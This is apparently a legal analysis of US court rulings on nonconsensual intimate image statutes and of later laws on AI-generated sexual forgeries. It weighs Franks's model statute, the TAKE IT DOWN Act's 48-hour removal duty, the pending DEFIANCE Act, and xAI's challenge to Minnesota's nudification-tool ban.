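Texas initially lost in *Ex parte Jones*. Prosecutors had charged Jordan Jones with disclosing a photograph of a woman's naked genitals and revealing her identity. The statute required that the disclosure cause harm, but not that Jones intend any. In 2018, the Texas Twelfth Court of Appeals applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down. The court was mainly concerned about people who receive a picture and pass it on without knowing anything about how it was made.

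Three months later, Vermont's Supreme Court upheld a statute that did require intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce. According to the court's opinions in *Vermont v. VanBuren*, reproduced by Justia, a woman sent nude pictures of herself to Anthony Coon through Facebook's private messaging service. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as Coon's girlfriend, got into his account without permission, posted the pictures publicly and tagged the woman in them. VanBuren told the woman she would "ruin" her, and asked a police officer whether he thought the woman had learned her lesson.

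The court rejected the obscenity argument because obscenity law protects the sensibilities of viewers, while this statute protected the person in the picture. It also declined to recognize a new category of unprotected speech before the US Supreme Court did. But it found the state's interest compelling, partly by making the same comparison with medical and financial records. It added that unlawfully disclosing a Social Security number can bring five years in prison.

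The court found the law narrowly tailored, citing its "rigorous intent element", its requirement that the disclosure would seriously harm a reasonable person, and its exemption for matters of public concern. In a footnote, the court cited Citron and Franks for the view that the First Amendment does not require a malicious motive, but expressed no opinion on whether they are right. Justice Skoglund dissented, arguing that the state could not override free speech to protect people "from their own folly" and that civil suits were a less restrictive remedy. The majority replied that fear of a large damages award can deter speech as much as fear of prosecution.

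The prosecution itself failed in June 2019. The court had read the statute to exclude pictures that the person depicted had already distributed in a way that undermined any reasonable expectation of privacy. It now held that the state had to prove this expectation as an element of the crime. Prosecutors had agreed that the woman and Coon were not in a relationship when she sent the pictures, and they had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private or that she had asked him to. The court therefore affirmed the 2016 dismissal of the charge, although the trial court had dismissed it for a different reason, that the law was unconstitutional.

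This result supports Franks's doubts about the phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy", though not quite for her reason. She feared that courts would import Fourth Amendment doctrine, but the Vermont court said that Fourth Amendment cases were of little help. The phrase caused trouble because the court judged privacy by the woman's relationship with Coon, although nothing suggests that Coon showed the pictures to anyone. VanBuren, who was not part of the exchange, took them from his account and admitted posting them for revenge. Franks's model statute, without its optional privacy clause, would probably have covered VanBuren's conduct.

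### *People v. Austin*

Bethany Austin had been with her fiancé, Matthew, for more than seven years. They shared an iCloud account, so messages to his phone also reached her iPad, and some of them contained nude photographs of a neighbor. Matthew and the neighbor knew that Austin had received the pictures, and three days later they were texting again. After the couple called off their wedding, Matthew told family and friends that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. Austin wrote a letter giving her side and enclosed four of the photographs and the text messages. Matthew learned of the letter from a cousin and went to the police.

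Prosecutors charged Austin under the Illinois statute with a felony carrying one to three years in prison. Her case was a hard test of a law with no malice requirement, because she had a plausible reason for sending the letter that had little to do with hurting the neighbor. The trial judge dismissed the charge, partly on the grounds that a woman who sends a nude selfie to her boyfriend has shared it with a "third party" and given up any expectation of privacy in it. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed by five votes to two. Justice Neville, who wrote the lead opinion, pointed out that the boyfriend is the second party to a private exchange, and held that agreeing to send a picture is separate from agreeing to its wider distribution.

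Both sides had assumed that strict scrutiny applied, but the majority chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The majority gave two independent reasons. First, the statute regulates how someone obtains and publishes an image, since sharing the same image with consent is legal. Second, the pictures were a purely private matter.

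The first reason is weaker because the statute depends on nudity as well as consent. Justice Garman observed in her dissent that it would be no crime to share, without consent, an unflattering picture of a clothed person obtained in the same private circumstances. Under *Reed*, a good purpose does not make a law content-neutral if its text singles out a subject. The private-matter argument is stronger, but *Snyder* and the other main precedent for it were civil suits. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, objected in a brief supporting Austin that the Illinois court had wrongly extended the distinction between public and private matters beyond tort law. Vermont's court had declined to take that step, though it suspected that the choice of test might make little practical difference.

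The majority accepted Franks's claim that the harm to the victim does not depend on the distributor's motive, so it thought a malice clause would not advance the state's interest in protecting privacy. It also said that a wrongful motive is "inherent in the act" of sharing such an image without consent. That is hard to believe of someone who shares a picture thoughtlessly or to explain a breakup. Franks's argument does not depend on this claim, since she maintains that many distributors do not wish to do harm.

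The majority also addressed the trial judge's examples of overbreadth. The statute's definition of sexual activity includes "any bondage", and the judge feared that it covered photographs of prisoners, slaves and escape artists. The majority read the word to mean only sexual bondage. It said that relatives could share nude sketches of a dead grandmother, because the law protects the living, and that an artist's model generally expects other people to see the work. In a 2024 Illinois Appellate Court case, a man convicted over a photograph that the trial court had found to depict bondage argued that the definition was unconstitutionally vague. He also challenged *Austin*'s use of intermediate scrutiny, but the appellate court has no power to overrule that decision.

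Finally, the majority quoted Franks's point that people can air their grievances without such images. Austin had not argued that leaving out the photographs would have stifled her speech, and the text messages alone would have shown the affair.

Garman, joined by Justice Theis, would have struck the law down under strict scrutiny. It required neither malice nor proof of harm, and in her view it could make it a felony to show a picture on a phone to the person in the next seat. She also thought the legislature could have tried civil suits and injunctions first. She wrote that the state has to prove such alternatives would fail, and that the majority had relied on law review articles to show it.

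At oral argument, a judge had asked about a person who receives an unwanted nude picture after a date and shows it to a friend. The state conceded that this would be a felony if the recipient knew or should have known that the picture was meant to stay private. Lee Rowland of the ACLU had raised nearly the same example against the federal bill in 2016. The majority did not address the example, but it said the privacy element limits the law to exchanges typical of a close relationship, which might protect the recipient. According to Austin's reply brief in the US Supreme Court, published by the free-speech group Media Coalition, Illinois later accepted that Austin would have broken the law even by showing the pictures to her mother, a therapist or a priest while seeking help.

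### Minnesota, Texas again and Indiana

Michael Casillas used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a video of her having sex with another man. He sent it to 44 people and posted it online, according to the Star Tribune, and received a sentence of nearly two years. In December 2019 Minnesota's Court of Appeals reversed his conviction. The judges found the law too broad because prosecutors did not have to prove an intent to harm, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota revenge porn law struck down by state appeals court*. Under the statute, intent to harass is only one of several factors that turn the basic offense into a felony.

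The Minnesota Supreme Court unanimously restored the law a year later. It agreed that the statute covered more than obscenity but held that it passed strict scrutiny, according to Justia's *State v. Casillas*. The court gave great weight to the harm. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Minnesota Supreme Court upholds revenge porn law* (2021), it wrote that victims' psychological profiles match those of sexual assault survivors. *Casillas* is better authority than *Austin* for Franks's view of motive because the Minnesota law survived a harder test.

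In May 2021 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals reversed the ruling in *Ex parte Jones*. It rejected the Illinois court's theory that such a law is content-neutral, because the harm comes from the picture's intimate content. It also rejected the argument that civil suits were an adequate alternative, reasoning that this argument would rule out every criminal law that restricts speech. But it upheld the statute only by reading it narrowly, to require the state to prove that Jones was at least reckless about whether the woman had consented and that he knowingly or recklessly revealed her identity.

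The court arrived at the recklessness standard that Franks put in her model statute the same year. It admitted that the statute would not reach people who forward a picture without knowing that consent is missing, and suggested that victims use copyright law against them. But copyright law doesn't help a victim whose partner took the picture, because the photographer normally owns the copyright. The court marked the opinion "Do Not Publish", which in Texas means that it is not binding precedent. By then the legislature had amended the statute to require intent to harm.

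In Indiana's case, the motive was closer to those that distributors commonly report in surveys. In March 2020 Conner Katz secretly filmed his girlfriend performing oral sex on him at his fraternity house and sent the video to a former girlfriend on Snapchat. Massa (2022), in *State of Indiana v. Conner Katz*, recounts that Katz later apologized and said he knew it was wrong. Nothing in the alleged facts suggests that he wanted to hurt the woman he filmed, so a motive requirement might well have defeated the charge. The trial court dismissed the case, relying on the first Texas ruling and the Minnesota appeals ruling. Higher courts had reversed both by the time Indiana's Supreme Court decided the appeal.

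Franks joined the Initiative's brief in the case. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They found it "plainly a content-based restriction", as quoted by the Free Speech Center, but held that it survived strict scrutiny even though it requires no intent to harm and uses a negligence standard for consent.

### Questions the rulings left open

These decisions bear out Franks's prediction that a well-drafted law can survive without a motive requirement. Vermont's ruling supports her less than the others do, because the court relied on the law's intent clause and did not decide whether the law needed it. Her privacy argument persuaded courts that the state's interest was compelling, but only the Illinois court used it to lower the level of scrutiny, and none of the courts in the five cases held that the images fell outside First Amendment protection.

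Some scholars think the courts should have gone further. Ribot argues that revenge porn should be a new category of unprotected speech, while *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide* recommends *Austin*'s approach and a more flexible balancing of interests instead of strict scrutiny. The US Supreme Court could settle the matter, but it declined to hear Austin's case in 2020 and Casillas's in 2021. These refusals were not rulings on the merits. Austin's petition asked the Court to require both strict scrutiny and a specific intent to cause harm.

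The Court's later decisions on other kinds of speech have mixed implications for image laws. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a billboard case, it held that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read the sign to apply it. This weakens the argument that image laws are content-based because someone has to look at the picture, but the laws still single out nudity and sex. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages, because the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. That is harder to say of a law that punishes disclosure itself.

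*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) could matter more. The Court held that a state cannot convict someone of making a threat unless he was at least reckless about whether others would take it as one. Threats are unprotected speech, so a defendant could argue that a state must prove at least recklessness to punish protected speech. That argument would count against the "should have known" standards in Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana, but not the recklessness standard in Franks's 2021 model.

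## Laws on synthetic intimate images, 2019 to 2026

The state laws that survived in court had been written for real photographs and videos. Franks's model statute is poorly suited to synthetic intimate images, which are realistic sexual images of identifiable people made or altered with software. Her main argument was that publishing a real picture exposes something private, which a fabricated picture does not do because the body in it belongs to someone else or to nobody. The phrase "reasonable expectation of privacy" is also hard to apply when the maker started from a photograph that the victim had posted publicly.

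The wording of the 2021 model is also a problem, because it covers an image of a person "whose intimate parts are exposed". If a man puts a colleague's face on a pornographic performer's body, the exposed parts are not the colleague's, and a court reading the text strictly might acquit him. Franks had also told legislators to exclude drawings, without explaining how to treat a fake that looks like a photograph.

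Synthetic intimate images were new when Franks's article appeared in 2017. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who inserted celebrities' faces into pornographic videos that year. *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground* (2021) cites a study that found nonconsensual pornography made up over 95 percent of deepfake videos in 2019.

### From privacy to deception

In *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* (2019), Franks and Ari Ezra Waldman argue for regulating deepfakes largely because they deceive people. They dispute the civil libertarian belief that truth wins in a free market of ideas, citing research on the "illusory truth effect", which makes people who repeatedly encounter a false claim more likely to remember it as true, even if they encounter it in a correction. They also reject the idea that the remedy for harmful speech is more speech, because a fake sex video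 looks just as real after the woman it depicts says it is fake.

Civil libertarians also warn that speech laws end up being used against minorities. Franks and Waldman reply that online majorities already harass minorities into silence, so leaving deepfakes unregulated also suppresses speech. They compare the warning to opposing rape laws because men have used the criminal law to subjugate women. Their point about unanswerable speech is the most persuasive, since the research on repetition mostly concerns headlines and factual claims. But an argument based on deception does not obviously apply to a fake that viewers know is fake.

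Franks addressed labeled fakes in *Written Statement of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (2024), submitted for a U.S. House of Representatives hearing at which Waldman testified in person. She recommended that Congress punish, at a minimum, the intentional distribution of sexually explicit, "photo-realistic" material that appears to depict an actual, identifiable person without that person's consent. The realism requirement excludes ordinary drawings. She also wanted the law to state that a disclaimer is no defense. The website MrDeepFakes had a name that made clear its videos were fake, but people in such videos still report feeling exposed and humiliated, and labels tend to disappear as others copy the file.

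Franks's constitutional argument is stronger for deceptive fakes than for labeled ones. She points out that governments have long punished defamation, fraud, impersonation and forgery, which usually involve deception. For fakes that fool nobody, she cites the tort of false light and the federal ban on "morphed" child pornography, which combines a real child's face with an adult's body. False light generally requires a misleading impression, which a clear label might prevent. The ban on morphed images is a closer comparison, but it protects children, and in 2002 the Supreme Court left open whether it is constitutional.

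Franks also told Congress that the harm from fake images is "virtually indistinguishable" from the harm from real ones. She cited her 2017 article on the harm from real images but no study comparing the two. The claim is plausible for a convincing fake that reaches the victim's employer or family, but less certain for one that everyone recognizes as false.

Her statement endorsed H.R. 3106, a House bill that CCRI had worked on. The bill covered anyone who disclosed a fake either with intent to "harass, annoy, threaten, alarm" or do substantial harm to the victim's finances or reputation, or with reckless disregard for whether it would cause harm. Franks had criticized similar wording in laws on real images, but this bill would have let prosecutors rely on recklessness alone, so it would have covered people who acted for money or amusement.

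### The Take It Down Act

In 2024, federal law still did not make it a crime to share real intimate images without consent. The House had passed the SHIELD Act in 2021, but the final Violence Against Women Act reauthorization of 2022 gave victims only a right to sue in federal court. It is unsettled whether victims of forged images can use that right, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General.

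The next bill followed an incident in October 2023. Classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools on pictures from the students' social media profiles, as *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes. Congress responded with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The Act made publishing real or forged intimate images a federal crime and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

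In the podcast *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), recorded shortly before the signing, Franks said that the criminal provision on real images came from the SHIELD Act. Congress had also adopted the term "digital forgery", which CCRI had suggested in 2019. The table compares the crimes in the Act with those in Franks's 2021 model.

| | Real images of adults | Forgeries of adults | Real or forged images of minors | 2021 model statute |
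|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly publishing online | Knowingly publishing online | Knowingly publishing online | Knowingly disclosing, or threatening to disclose, by any means |
| Consent or privacy | Knew or should have known of a reasonable expectation of privacy | No consent to publication; mental state not specified | Not an element | Knew or recklessly disregarded the risk of no consent; privacy clause optional |
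| Harm or purpose | Intended or actual harm | Intended or actual harm | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | Not an element |
| Voluntary public or commercial exposure | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Matters of public concern | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded | Public-interest exception |
| Maximum prison term | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years | Not specified |

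The Act punishes threats to publish an intimate image separately, with shorter maximum terms if the image is a forgery. An image counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish it from an authentic one.

Because a privacy test fits fabricated images poorly, Congress used consent as the test for forgeries and kept the expectation of privacy, which Franks had thought ambiguous, for real images. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) argues that the privacy test can still protect someone who agreed to have a picture made. The Act also provides that agreeing to create an image, or showing it to one person, does not establish consent to its publication, which is close to Franks's view that consent is contextual. But consent is not an element of the crime for real images, so defendants can still argue, as in the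 Vermont case, that the victim had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

The Act covers only online publication, which goes against Franks's advice. It leaves out Bethany Austin's letter and the glossy prints sent by FedEx. The Act also does not define "publish", as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes, so a private message to one friend might not count.

Under one exception, a woman who receives an unsolicited nude picture may share it to seek support or help. This resolves the example that Lee Rowland of the ACLU raised against the 2016 bill. Franks objected to another exception, for a person who publishes an intimate image "of himself or herself". It was probably meant to protect people who post their own pictures, but it does not require the person to be alone in the picture. A defendant like Conner Katz in Indiana, who was in the video he shared, could try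 to use this exception. Franks said CCRI had repeatedly warned the bill's sponsors about it.

### Harm to adults and purpose toward minors

The harm clause for adults is much less restrictive than the motive requirements Franks opposed, because prosecutors may prove actual harm instead of intent. A site owner who wants only advertising money is guilty if publication causes psychological, financial or reputational harm and the other elements are present. The clause can still hinder prosecution when images circulate in secret. A woman whose images stay in a closed group may suffer no obvious harm until an investigator tells her about them, and the defense could argue that learning about them hurt her more than the publication did.

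Franks nonetheless called the criminal provisions "pretty good" and better than most state laws. Her reasons for opposing motive requirements do not rule out requiring proof of actual harm, though her model statute does not require it. But the harm clause makes liability depend partly on the victim's reaction, which the person publishing the image may not have foreseen.

When the person depicted is a minor, the Act requires proof of the poster's purpose, and proof of actual harm can't replace it. It covers a student who posts a classmate's picture to humiliate her and a seller who wants to arouse customers. This leaves the gap Franks warned about, because a student who shares the picture as gossip, with neither aim, might escape liability, even though the same conduct toward an adult would be a crime if it caused harm.

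The purpose requirement has a reasonable explanation. The Act leaves the most explicit images to federal child pornography law, which already covers them. The remaining images include simple nudity, and the requirement protects parents who post innocent bath pictures. An exception for ordinary family photographs, like the one in England and Wales, would protect those parents without also protecting the student.

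### The 48-hour removal duty

CCRI welcomed the criminal ban but had "serious reservations" about the bill because of its removal provision. The group called that provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and likely to be counterproductive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. Franks said on the podcast that the provision was vague and overbroad under the First Amendment, and hoped technology companies would ask a court to block it.

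The text supports her overbreadth objection. The crime excludes matters of public concern and voluntary exposure in commercial settings, but the removal section has neither exclusion. It applies to any "intimate visual depiction" published without the depicted person's consent. A naked prisoner recognizable in a news photograph could apparently demand its removal, even though publishing it would not be a crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) made the same objection. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) warned senators in a joint letter that the system would remove lawful speech.

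The Take It Down Act also does little to deter false complaints. A removal request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual. Copyright law, by contrast, requires complainants to swear under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act, and makes them liable for knowing misrepresentations. It also lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, an option the Take It Down Act does not provide.

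A platform risks action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if it removes too little, but it is immune from liability for removing too much in good faith if unlawful publication is apparent from the facts. Becca Branum of CDT pointed out on the podcast that a single post earns a platform almost nothing, so deleting it is cheaper. Franks feared that many false complaints would delay help for real victims.

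Her argument that the removal duty might accidentally omit deepfakes is weaker. It rests on the term "intimate visual depiction", which comes from the 2022 law, and she reads that law as covering only authentic images. But the Act defines a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" created by software or other technological means, which implies that forgeries are one type of intimate visual depiction. A court would therefore have a good textual reason to include them.

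Supporters stressed the harm caused by delay. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, from the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), describes survivors' efforts to remove images from several platforms as long and often fruitless. The 48-hour deadline would have helped Holly Jacobs, the founder of CCRI, but she would still have had to complain to each site, and platforms are only required to look for known identical copies.

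*Take It Down Act*, by the anti-sexual violence organization RAINN, responds to free speech objections by saying that the law targets only knowing publication and protects journalism and art. That describes the law's criminal section better than its removal section. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Is on Sound Legal Footing* correctly points out that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, child sexual abuse material or speech integral to crime, but a platform has to remove an image before any court has decided whether it falls into one of those categories.

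The criminal provisions applied from May 2025. The first conviction came in April 2026, against a person in Ohio who had made and distributed AI images, according to LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law, creating national framework*. That was before the May 19, 2026, deadline for platforms to set up their removal systems, so the case is not evidence of how the removal duty works. The FTC can act when a platform fails to "reasonably comply", which gives it considerable discretion. Franks doubted that a politicized FTC would use that discretion evenly. She also wondered why Congress had extended the agency's authority to nonprofits, since she knew of none among the worst distributors.

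### State laws and the DEFIANCE Act

States began to legislate well before Congress did. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Unless You Live in One of Five States* counted California, New York, Texas, Virginia and Georgia as the states with deepfake laws, though Texas criminalized only deepfake election videos. California and New York let victims sue, while Virginia and Georgia relied on criminal prosecution. In March 2024, Franks still wrote of only "a handful" of state laws on deepfake pornography, but most states have since passed one. By comparison, every state except South Carolina had a criminal law on real intimate images by May 2025.

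The dispute about motive extends to these laws. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, promotes a state bill against distributing AI images of an identifiable person "with the intent to cause harm". Joyful Heart Foundation's *Image-Based Abuse Legislative Recommendations* (2025) advises states to drop intent requirements because they make prosecution harder. The argument against NetChoice's wording is much the same as the argument against intent requirements in laws on real images.

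A second federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, follows Franks's advice more closely on several points. It would let victims sue over forgeries, which would end the uncertainty about the 2022 law. The table compares the bill's treatment of forgeries of adults with the minimum Franks recommended in 2024 and with the Take It Down Act. The bill's terms are given as reported in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

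| | Franks's 2024 minimum | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Criminal and civil | Criminal | Civil |
| Mental state as to consent | Not specified | Not specified | Knew or recklessly disregarded |
| Intended or actual harm | Not required | One of the two required | Not required |
| Label saying the image is fake | No defense | Not addressed | No defense |
| Making an image without sharing it | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

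A defendant could argue under the Take It Down Act that a large "FAKE" label across a picture makes it distinguishable from an authentic one when "viewed as a whole". Prosecutors could answer that the test applies to the depiction and not to the words on top of it. Congress could have avoided this argument by adopting Franks's recommendation.

In 2024, Franks praised an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act for covering people who make, request or possess forgeries, but she thought its lack of a criminal penalty would severely limit its effect. The Take It Down Act has since made publishing forgeries a crime. The current version of the DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue under a pseudonym and recover damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

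The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, warns on its campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if Congress adjourns without passing the bill. Fight for the Future and CDT both support the bill but opposed the removal duty in the Take It Down Act, which suggests that they object less to liability for forgeries than to takedowns without adequate safeguards.

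### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota went further by regulating the technology. Its 2026 law, House File 1606, bans tools that generate a realistic "intimate part" not shown in the original image, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Companies face fines of $500,000 for "each unlawful access, download or use" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Musk's x.AI sues Minnesota over 'nudification' ban*). ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) calls the ban the first state law of its kind.

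Elon Musk's company xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" (quoted in Cortright, *xAI Argues Minnesota's Ban on 'Nudification' Violates the First Amendment*, 2026). On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). The judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, so the ruling is weak evidence that the law is constitutional. On October 2, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

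The rulings on real images only partly support Minnesota's ban, because the defendants in those cases had shown the images to other people. A ban on tools also applies to a fake that its maker never shares and that therefore deceives nobody. The district judge described the state's interest as protecting the public from the "dissemination of sexualized images", in the words of Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. If dissemination is the harm, xAI can argue that punishing distributors would restrict less speech than banning the tools.

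Minnesota's best answer is that punishment comes too late, because a student can make a fake and send it to a whole school within minutes. Franks also told Congress in 2024 that a harmful image may never truly be removed once it is online, but she was arguing for criminal penalties to deter offenders, not for a ban on tools.
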